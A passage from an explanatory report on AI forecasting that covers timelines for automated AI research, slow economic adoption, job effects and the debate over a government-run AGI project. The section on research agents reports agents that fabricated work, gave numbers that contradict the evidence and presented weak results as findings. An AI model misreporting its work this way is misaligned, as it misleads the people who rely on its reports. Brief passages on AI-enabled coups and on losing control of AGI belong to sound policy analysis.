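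When METR told the two groups to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, their forecasts came close together, at 20.5% for the specialists and 18% for the superforecasters. They would have learned little from success on day-long tasks, because many participants already expected it by 2027. The groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. The specialists' median probability was over 18% for each of four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5% for each. One group had eight people and the other ten, so any of these medians could move if one or two participants changed their minds, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

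The 20% may already be too low. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and METR thinks Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace again since then. Together, these increases imply a pace more than three times that before April 2024. Neither study measured exactly what the pilot asked about, and Anthropic would have to sustain this pace for two years. Still, an outcome that both groups considered unlikely in 2025 no longer looks far-fetched.

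Interviews show more of the reasoning behind such numbers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers came from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Seventeen described much the same path as the AI Futures Model: AI becomes very good at coding, then at carrying out parts of a research project, then at whole projects. One company researcher thought that a model really good at coding was "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. Predictions diverged after that point, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

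It is hard to say which side is better placed to judge. Company researchers see models and internal results that academics don't, but they have chosen to work there, and many own shares. The sample leaned towards people who take the idea seriously, since the team found many participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal contacts. The team invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part.

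### Where individual forecasters stood

METR's report led forecasters to revise their timelines in November 2026. One of the most alarming forecasts came from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview, Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, notes that Christiano stressed how uncertain any such date is. Häggström had begun to shorten his own timelines the week before, and the interview led him to shorten them further.

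The interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, expects superintelligence by 2030. He still holds the view he had argued for a year and a half, that models are much less useful than they appear because they learn poorly on the job. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a reader objects that daily work with AI shows no sign of an approaching explosion. Patel agrees that people who think a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work are "totally wrong", but he doesn't think this rules out superintelligence within a few years.

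Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction and that some people are overreacting. He also criticizes forecasters for not believing Anthropic and OpenAI earlier, since both had been describing their internal pace for months.

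Ege Erdil is a well-informed sceptic whose work on computer chess suggested that software progress would not sustain itself. His median for full automation is 2040, but Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that he gives about 20% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that a serious plan is needed at either probability.

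François Chollet rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues cite him among the critics who argue that diminishing returns and other basic limits will keep self-improving systems from rapidly advancing beyond human understanding. His objection is to the feedback loop, so automated coders could still arrive soon even if he is right. The psychologist Gary Marcus has been sceptical about near-term abilities as well. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast the kind of progress in mathematics that AI went on to make, and that Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

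Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", is less certain about how fast AI self-improvement will go than the scenario might suggest. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he writes that he doesn't know and doubts anyone else does. He says it could fizzle out for lack of computing power, "or it could go vertical".

### What the revisions reveal

When a forecaster changes dates four times in twenty months, some of the movement is arithmetic. The invented forecast used earlier gave a 20% chance of arrival in 2027 and a median in 2030. If 2027 passes without the milestone, the midpoint of the remaining 80% is the end of 2031. The median has moved back by more than a year, although the forecaster has learned only that the milestone didn't arrive in 2027. A date that slips a little each year is therefore weak evidence of a bad method. Dates that move earlier can't be explained this way and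 must come from new evidence or a changed opinion.

If a forecaster uses all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April, August and November 2026. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so they are only weak evidence that the group was reacting too slowly, as Mowshowitz thinks. The acceleration that its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance is better evidence that its ranges were too narrow, at least for how soon AI would start to speed up research.

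AI Futures Project expects another year of evidence to reduce the uncertainty on average. But it says the range of likely dates could easily widen if progress disappointed, because the probability would then spread over many later years.

The group has also changed its method about as often as its dates, from time horizons to uplift and revenue and then to a set of trend lines. Each change was reasonable, but together they have left no version in place long enough for anyone to score it on the question it was built to answer. Sarma and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of the field, which has hardly any resolved forecasts to check its methods against.

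The smaller predictions in "AI 2027" are the nearest thing to a fair test, because they have been fixed since April 2025. Events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace in the February 2026 count and 75% in July, and the August estimate was 70% to 90%. At 80%, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from about June 2027 to September 2028, instead of filling 2027. This assumes that a company can keep up that pace through the hardest part, where the scenario relies on a feedback loop that nobody has yet observed at full strength.

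In Todd's wider comparison of forecasts, the people who expected fast progress were also more accurate. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two passed $100 billion in July.

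Todd published his comparison in October, which biases it somewhat toward finding that forecasts were too low. Events can show before the year is over that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but no one can confirm that one was too high until December. His examples also come mainly from mathematics, coding and revenue. Forecasting those well doesn't show that someone can predict when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, because such a researcher would also need research taste.

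The August forecasts differ greatly in how soon events could prove them wrong. Kokotajlo gave only a 10% chance that there would still be no automated coder after April 2030, assuming companies go as fast as they can. Lifland's range would still hold if there were none for another four decades.

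## From automated research to a changed economy

Most of these dates refer to what AI can do inside the company that builds it. People elsewhere would notice a superhuman AI researcher only when its results affected their jobs, the prices they pay or their safety. How soon that happens depends on how much people use AI and what that use changes, two stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish from capability.

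AI use looks widespread when measured by the number of users. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated in February that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems weekly. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%.

Counting hours gives a different picture. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, cite a study of the United States in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025). In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study put the resulting rise in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%. Both ends of that range fit a simple product, with a gain of 25% in the hours that people work with AI:

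rise in productivity = share of hours worked with AI × gain in those hours

Better models increase the productivity gain from AI, but the gain stays small unless people also use AI for more of their work. If AI did 3.5% of all work instantly, productivity would rise by only 3.6%.

### The case that adoption sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a category that for them includes electricity and the internet, so the label allows for large effects. They expect AI's effects to take decades and people to stay in control of it. They describe four stages between a new AI method and a changed economy, each limited in how fast it can happen: researchers invent the method, companies build products with it, people and firms decide to use the products, and society adjusts its workplaces, laws and habits.

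In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI research will suddenly automate itself. But they argue that AI will change the economy slowly "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". On their view, an intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a laboratory while the economy outside it changed slowly.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously enough to test for it. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. They think many AI executives ignore such bottlenecks, while many critics treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

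### Work without a checkable answer

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. In law, for example, sorting requests by subject has right answers, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about how to write a filing. Automating filings would change the profession far more than automating the sorting.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked for this gap in AI research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for chips to work on each question. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would any submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers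 scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents proposed much the same ideas as the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. The graders had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer. But the agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a lack of resources was probably not the main problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

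Results from other sciences are no better. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents wrote 135 follow-up papers on problems set by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. A scientist who has to check every claim for fabrication may save little time by delegating the work.

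However, agents can complete at least some long, messy tasks outside a benchmark. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. It needed human help once, after forgetting where it had stored some credentials.

These tests also don't establish that the gap between checkable and open-ended work is growing, because they measure it at only one time. AI may be improving quickly at open-ended work, as METR's results on evaluation design suggest, and even faster at checkable work. A superhuman AI researcher would, by definition, have closed the gap in one field.

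### How fast organisations can change

The electric motor is the standard precedent for slow adoption. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

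An AI that could do any remote job might not follow this pattern. Factory owners had to work out how to use a motor, but such an AI could read the company's files, ask colleagues about anything that wasn't written down, and help plan the reorganisation. Companies already know how to take on remote staff, and a new employee usually settles in within months. A new firm could also start with AI workers and have no old routines to change.

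Narayanan and Kapoor accept that general models have made some products, such as translation software, much easier to build, but they reply that this hasn't happened where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing on real roads. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so AI might have to learn it separately in each one.

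This reply is strong if AI needs a great many attempts to learn a job, but much weaker if AI can learn on the job as quickly as a person does. As Patel stresses, today's models can't do that. The most important disagreement here is probably whether automated researchers would soon find a way to build models that can.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Adoption often follows an S-curve, on which the ratio of hours worked with AI to hours worked without it doubles at a steady rate. If d is the doubling time and s is the starting share of hours, the time until AI plays a part in half of all working hours is:

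T = d × log₂[(1 − s) / s]

The table starts from the two estimates for August 2024.

| Ratio doubles every | Half of hours, starting from 3.5% | Half of hours, starting from 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | start of 2027 | 2028 |
| 1 year | 2029 | 2032 |
| 3 years | end of 2038 | 2047 |

It is hard to tell from the early part of the curve which row is right. Starting from 0.5%, AI would play a part in 2.0% of working hours after two years if the ratio doubled every year, and 0.8% if it doubled every three. If AI raised productivity by 25% in those hours, overall productivity would differ by 0.3% between the two cases, too little to detect in national statistics. This supports a point made in *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first without making it continuous with earlier technologies.

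### Trials, laws and attacks

Some steps take time however capable the software is. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of statistics to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or setting insurance terms. Most still relied on decades-old methods, largely because people can understand them and anticipate their failures. A newer tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, shows why hospitals are careful. It was supposed to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

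Drug development is the usual example of a legal and physical bottleneck. Suppose finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the total would fall from twelve years to eight, making the process only 1.5 times as fast. If regulators also found a safe way to halve the testing time, the total would fall to four years, making the process three times as fast. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people who point out the bottleneck too often stop there instead of asking how to make trials faster.

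Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. A single group can break into computers as soon as it has a capable model, and a military could use one long before the rest of the economy does. The writer Derek Thompson accepts their argument about jobs, pointing to average economic growth and unemployment below 5%, but rejects their conclusions about safety.

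Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and that society can strengthen its defences. That is reasonable, but defences have to be widely adopted to work, so the slow adoption that is reassuring about jobs also makes attacks more dangerous. If an AI finds a flaw in common software, an attacker needs only one hospital that hasn't installed the fix, while defenders have to get the fix to every hospital.

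### What has happened to jobs

Call centres are a good place to look for early effects, because chatbots can already do part of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) finds that worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year decline. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs kept pace with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while other office jobs continued to grow. This makes a general slump an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't prove that chatbots are the cause.

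The decline has hurt many of the people who leave. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8% of those who move get jobs in technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

Yet the Philippines, a centre of the industry, is still hiring. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan reports that contact centres and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7%. Both figures can be right, because the worldwide decline began in rich countries, some of whose work may have moved abroad, and because the Philippine total covers more than call centres. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is fuelling the industry's expansion, as quoted in Rogelberg's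 *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*.

Punongbayan also cites a study in which support staff with AI help resolved 15% more problems an hour. If customers brought the same number of problems, a company with that gain would need 13% fewer staff (1/1.15 = 0.87). If lower costs brought in 15% more business, it would need as many staff as before. A worldwide fall of 5.3% could mean that only some companies have made the gain, or that growing demand has offset part of it.

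Effects on the wider labour market are harder to find. In June 2026, Yale's Budget Lab saw no clear relation between AI use and US employment. In August, Stanford researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers in other occupations, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. The researchers did not claim that AI was the cause.

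Employment in a profession can also hold up for a long time as AI gets better at its work. Narayanan, in a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan doesn't attribute this to any identified skill at which radiologists outperform AI.

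All of this is consistent with slow diffusion of the AI that employers have had so far, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI that could do any remote job, since no employer has had one.

### A superhuman researcher on Monday

Suppose that on a Monday a company finds that it has a superhuman AI researcher, though one that may still write poor legal briefs.

On almost any view, the economy would look the same a month after a company automated its AI research. The company might have much better training methods, but it would have the same chips, and a large training run can take longer than a month. Computer security could already have changed. If the company's models were also good at finding flaws in software, anyone who controlled or stole the models could use them immediately. The damage would depend on how quickly defenders could install patches.

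After a year, the economic effect would depend mainly on whether the gains had spread beyond AI research. If AI can learn other open-ended work only through experience in those fields, the company might be selling an excellent AI programmer and mathematician to offices that otherwise work much as before. If the automated researcher had found a way for AI to learn any job quickly, the company could offer an AI worker for every remote job. The number of employers using them would then depend on how quickly organisations change. Software firms and new businesses would probably switch first, and hospitals and government departments much later.

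After five years, remote work could be unrecognisable if organisations had adapted quickly. Anything that needs construction, a licence or a human trial would depend on physical and legal steps. For example, if testing takes eight years, a drug that AI designed in the first month would still be in trials. If regulators had halved the testing time at the start, the drug would have been on sale for almost a year.

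## The prediction of a government takeover

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to intervene if a company had a superhuman AI researcher. In *The Project*, the fourth part of "Situational Awareness", he predicts that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He compares letting a startup develop superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

He expects attitudes in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027, when AI would be starting to automate office work and some shock would make the danger clear. For example, a model might help novices make biological weapons, or investigators might find Chinese spies inside the leading companies. The companies would then merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The intelligence explosion would begin there by 2028 or 2029.

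Aschenbrenner allows for outright nationalization but thinks a smoother arrangement is more likely. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. They would agree to this "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). He notes that this would give them more freedom than is usual with weapons of mass destruction, since private firms that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess a finished one.

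The prediction of "some form of" project has a weak reading, in which national security officials are closely involved in frontier AI, and a strong one, which requires the merger, the secure site and the trillions of dollars. The weak version is much more likely, and the government's measures of 2026 have so far come closer to it, but only the strong version resembles the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

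### "Will" and "should"

Aschenbrenner writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that it concerns what will happen and not what ought to. Yet most of the chapter consists of reasons to want the Project, and he ends them by calling it the only sane option. What connects the two is his confidence that officials will find the same reasons convincing. Once superintelligence is clearly a matter of national security, he is sure "this is how the men and women in DC will look at it". Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

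1. There are strong reasons for the government to lead the development of superintelligence.
2. Officials will recognise those reasons in time.
3. They will then choose to lead the work, instead of regulating it or buying the results.
4. They will manage to set the project up by 2028.

A reader can accept the first step and doubt the other three. The prediction could also come true even if the first step is false, because governments sometimes act on bad arguments. For the same reason, opinions about whether a takeover would be good are weak evidence about whether it will happen. Adam Thierer, for example, argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution prompts the same call for central control. From the left, Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that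 AI is a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be trusted with.

Aschenbrenner calls the Project inevitable. If that means a probability of at least 90%, the last three steps must have an average probability of about 97% (0.9^(1/3) = 0.965), which is high given that he describes Washington as dysfunctional.

He gives five reasons for the first step, and it helps his case that any one of them might be enough to move officials. But a reason supports the strong version only if dealing with it would require a government-led project.

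### Military power

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to determine which country is strongest. He thinks it will probably make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide the outcome of a war.

If so, armed forces will badly want AI, but they needn't run its development. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, steel and computers, which the US government buys from an open industry. The government guards only the last few steps, in which a contractor turns ordinary inputs into a bomber or a submarine. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state oversees nearly all of their supply chain. If AI becomes a weapon only after someone adds secret data, plans and equipment, the government can protect those additions and let companies sell the rest.

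Defenders can reply that a superintelligence could supply most of the additions itself, so anyone who copied the model would have most of the weapon. This reply is good for the system Aschenbrenner describes but much weaker for a model that still needs expert direction, so the premise depends on the speed-up in AI research. Aschenbrenner more or less accepts this, since he says regulation might be appropriate if AI developed more slowly.

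### Who gives the orders

The second reason is that no chief executive should command a superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a company that had one could plausibly overthrow the US government. He also distrusts the companies' own safeguards, which he says failed the first time anyone tested them. By contrast, courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long kept the government's weapons in check.

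Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is helpful insofar as it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But the nuclear chain of command is an odd model for avoiding that danger, because the US president alone can decide to launch. According to Gibbons, most Americans are uncomfortable with this, members of Congress have proposed limits, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. She also points out that a missile does harm directly, whereas the harm from AI comes later, when people misuse a model that a company has released. A chain of command controls direct harm much better than it controls later misuse.

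More fundamentally, the safeguards Aschenbrenner relies on depend on human cooperation, which AI could make unnecessary. A general's refusal matters because nobody can carry out the order without soldiers. In a footnote, he observes that a chief executive planning a coup would not need the staff's help, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a president whose army and ministries ran on AI. Moving command from a company to the state brings in elections and courts, but it also puts the most powerful technology and the armed forces under the same control.

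Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, who make the most detailed case for preparing a project, concede much of this. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) warn that a political appointee on a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. They want safeguards from the start, such as independent approval of major decisions, protection for whistleblowers, and a rule that nobody may use a highly persuasive AI alone. They admit that no one has experience designing such a system.

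Their other reply is that a superintelligence controlled by the Chinese Communist Party would have no democratic checks. That is a reason to want an American project to finish first, but it applies to a private project too.

### Spies

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone makes the Project necessary. A model's weights, its numerical settings, fit in a file, so a thief who copies them has the model. He doubts any private company could hold off a determined effort by Chinese intelligence to steal them. The researchers would need strict vetting and constant monitoring, and the data centres would need physical protection that only a government can provide.

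Harris and Harris consider it almost certain that China has penetrated all the leading American AI companies. They add that a breakthrough could reach the Chinese military before it reaches the Pentagon, because US agencies are not allowed to spy on American firms. They also toured a data centre with former special forces operators, who thought an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable the $2 billion site. Its head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months.

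Outsiders can't check much of this, because most of the witnesses are anonymous and the published text is heavily redacted. But even if all of it is accurate, it mainly shows that the companies need help with security. The government could set standards, vet staff and share intelligence while the companies kept running the research. Harris and Harris recommend many such steps whether or not a national project follows. Some of the weaknesses they found would also affect a government site, which would need the same Chinese-made electrical equipment.

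State control does not guarantee secrecy either. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

Knowledge can also get out without theft. In a joint report on Chinese AI published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the country's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One way to extract them is to train another model on an American model's answers. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent this as long as the public can use the model. The finding supports Aschenbrenner in one respect, since it suggests that locking up American models would slow China down, but doing so would require the companies to stop selling their best products.

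### Promises under competition

The fourth reason is that competition will weaken the companies' safety promises. A company that pauses alone falls behind, so a pause works only if its rivals pause too. If four companies each have an independent 80% chance of keeping a promise to pause, the chance that all four keep it is only 41% (0.8⁴). Merging the companies removes this problem, although a law or a binding agreement might too.

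The race with China, which the Project is supposed to win, would continue after a domestic merger. Aschenbrenner imagines the Project's leaders deciding whether ambiguous safety tests justify delaying the next training run by three months, just as intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the current model. A government that has described the race as a matter of national survival might find it harder to wait than a company would. Harris and Harris expect the same pressure and think it could push a project to deploy its systems before anyone knows how to control them. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government would cope, but he claims that startups would do worse.

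### Stopping the spread

Aschenbrenner thinks someone has to keep superintelligence away from hostile states and terrorists, and that only the United States could lead the effort. Close allies would pool their work, as Britain and the United States did with nuclear research under the wartime Quebec Agreement. Other countries would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up superintelligence projects of their own, a bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

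The nuclear bargain is enforceable partly because bomb material is hard to make and the plants that make it are hard to hide. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a very large cluster of chips. But the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, by about sixfold a year on the higher of the estimates given earlier. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today could be matched three years from now with about 5 × 10²⁴, less than GPT-4 needed. Limits on chips would delay the spread of such models, but governments would have to keep tightening them.

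Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make the task even harder. Aschenbrenner expected them to be a couple of years behind the leaders. The House Homeland Security Committee now describes Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier and widely used across the American economy. Washington can't recall copies people have already downloaded. It could still try to restrict access to the chips needed for the next generation of models, but this is a strong argument for government action more than for a government laboratory.

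### Covid and the atomic bomb

Aschenbrenner expects officials to act, however passive they look now, because of two historical cases. One is the US response to Covid. He recalls that almost nobody in authority took the virus seriously in late February 2020. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP.

The atomic bomb project also started slowly. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, and the government formed a committee. Enrico Fermi, who would later build the first reactor, waited months for $6,000 in research money. The British concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was possible, but the American committee ignored their report for months. The full effort began only in December 1941, about 28 months after Einstein's letter.

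These cases show that present inaction is poor evidence against a later takeover. But they give little evidence that a takeover is likely, because a government that will never take over would be just as inactive now. Aschenbrenner picked two emergencies in which the state eventually acted, but computing and the internet also mattered to the armed forces, and no comparable takeover followed.

The US response to Covid also fits the prediction less well than it seems to. The government spent enormous sums and ordered vaccines in advance, but left drug companies to develop and make them. That supports Aschenbrenner's expectation of sudden spending and large contracts, but not his expectation of a merger.

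The atomic case doesn't give a date for the Project either, because the date depends on which event is treated as the equivalent of Einstein's letter. If it is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Project was due in March 2025. If it is the first official call for such a project, in November 2024, the due date is March 2027.

### One buyer or hundreds of millions

Frontier AI differs from the Manhattan Project, whose only customer was the US government. Companies developed frontier AI to sell, and hundreds of millions of people were using it before any government considered taking it over.

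| | Atomic bomb | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | one government | hundreds of millions of people |
| Yearly cost | 0.4% of US GDP at its peak | about 1% of US GDP in 2025 |
| Who paid | the state | mostly private investors |
| Secrecy | even the vice president didn't know | electricity use gives a large site away |

The table's figure for the cost of AI comes from the $300 billion that Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, a programme that took the same share of output as the Manhattan Project at its peak would cost $120 billion a year, well under half of what those companies were expected to spend. In 1942 the state paid for something that no company would have built, whereas a state AI project of that size would add to work that companies were already funding on a larger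 scale.

Aschenbrenner replies that military technology often ends up in civilian use. Boeing built bombers with the US government and then used what it had learned to make the 707 airliner. He expects private uses of superintelligence to flourish in the same way after the initial danger has passed. But AI companies already have civilian customers, unlike Boeing when it was working on the bombers. A project that took the companies' best researchers and chips would have to either cut services that people rely on or find a way to keep selling them.

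A government that took over AI development would also have to deal with investors. The historian Adam Tooze argues that AI differs from the Manhattan Project in its political economy. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb programme would not have crashed the stock market. He also thinks the analogy is popular because it is comforting, since everyone knows the world survived the nuclear arms race. A Chinese version of his argument, Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), notes that the White House itself has linked its Genesis Mission for AI to the Manhattan Project.

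Fear of a crash would make officials reluctant to seize companies or close popular products. This makes contracts more likely than confiscation, as Aschenbrenner expected, but it also makes any deep takeover less likely. However, a government whose economy depends on a few AI companies might rescue them if they failed, which would be a different route to state control.

### The commission's proposal

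In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, an official body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, proposed something close to the Project. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The executive branch would gain the power to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts orders at the front of a supplier's queue. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

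This shows that the idea had spread from San Francisco to Washington, though the commission can only advise Congress. It does not independently confirm Aschenbrenner's forecast, because Harris and Harris credit his essay with bringing the idea into the mainstream, and officials who read a forecast can help make it come true.

The proposal also gave few details. It defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different standards, and the second is close to superintelligence. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese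 government any day of the week." His reply addresses who should have AGI but doesn't explain how anyone would keep control of it.

Critics objected that the full report, nearly 800 pages long, offered no evidence that China was racing towards AGI. Kuiken argued that the United States should always assume that China might surprise it, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to raise the alarm. This caution is reasonable when preparing defences, but it is a poor reason to start a race, because no evidence about China could ever count against it. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns that treating AI like a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dangers of the arms race.

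A year later the commission had other priorities. The first recommendation on its 2025 list was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

### Who would run it

Even people who want a national project doubt that the government could manage one. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists who spoke to Harris and Harris, including some inside the government, thought the government would do a poor job of running frontier AI from day to day. The work moves too fast for the government, which can't deploy talent and money quickly enough. Harris and Harris would probably give responsibility to the Department of Energy, but limit the department to high-level supervision and to monitoring security, control of the AI and the chain of command. The companies would do the research, and investors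 would receive profits from any model the project could safely sell.

This is much less than the government being "at the helm", and it has its own dangers. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that a superintelligence cluster would use too much power to hide. China would know about it from the start, and Harris and Harris expect it to speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project. They therefore want the project to include offensive operations against Chinese AI from the first day. They accept that this risks escalation, but argue that private companies close to superintelligence would also provoke sabotage.

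Funding is the other obstacle. Harris and Harris think Congress would probably fund the whole project only after AI had indisputably shown abilities like those of a weapon of mass destruction. They warn that by then it would be too late to start a project with reasonable security.

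## Degrees of state control and what governments have done

A government can control AI companies without waiting for Congress to fund a national project. A company's owners hold its shares and collect its profits, but someone else can decide what it builds, who may use the result and when. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel but no seat on its board. In June 2026 it owned no part of Anthropic, yet the Commerce Department used a letter to take the company's two most capable models off the market within hours.

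The main forms of control run roughly from light to heavy:

| Form | What the state gains | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing terms | conditions on the products it buys | investors |
| Disclosure | information about models and computing clusters | investors |
| Testing before release | early use of a model and a chance to object | investors |
| Licensing | a veto over release | investors |
| Export control | a veto over use by foreigners | investors |
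| Equity stakes | a share of profits, sometimes votes | investors and the state |
| Compelled production | a say in what the company makes | investors |
| Seizure | every decision | the state |

Only equity stakes and seizure change who owns the company. The order is approximate, because any of these forms can be mild or severe. For example, a licence that every applicant receives within a week restricts a company less than a purchasing term that the government backs with a threat to ruin the company.

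### Soft nationalization

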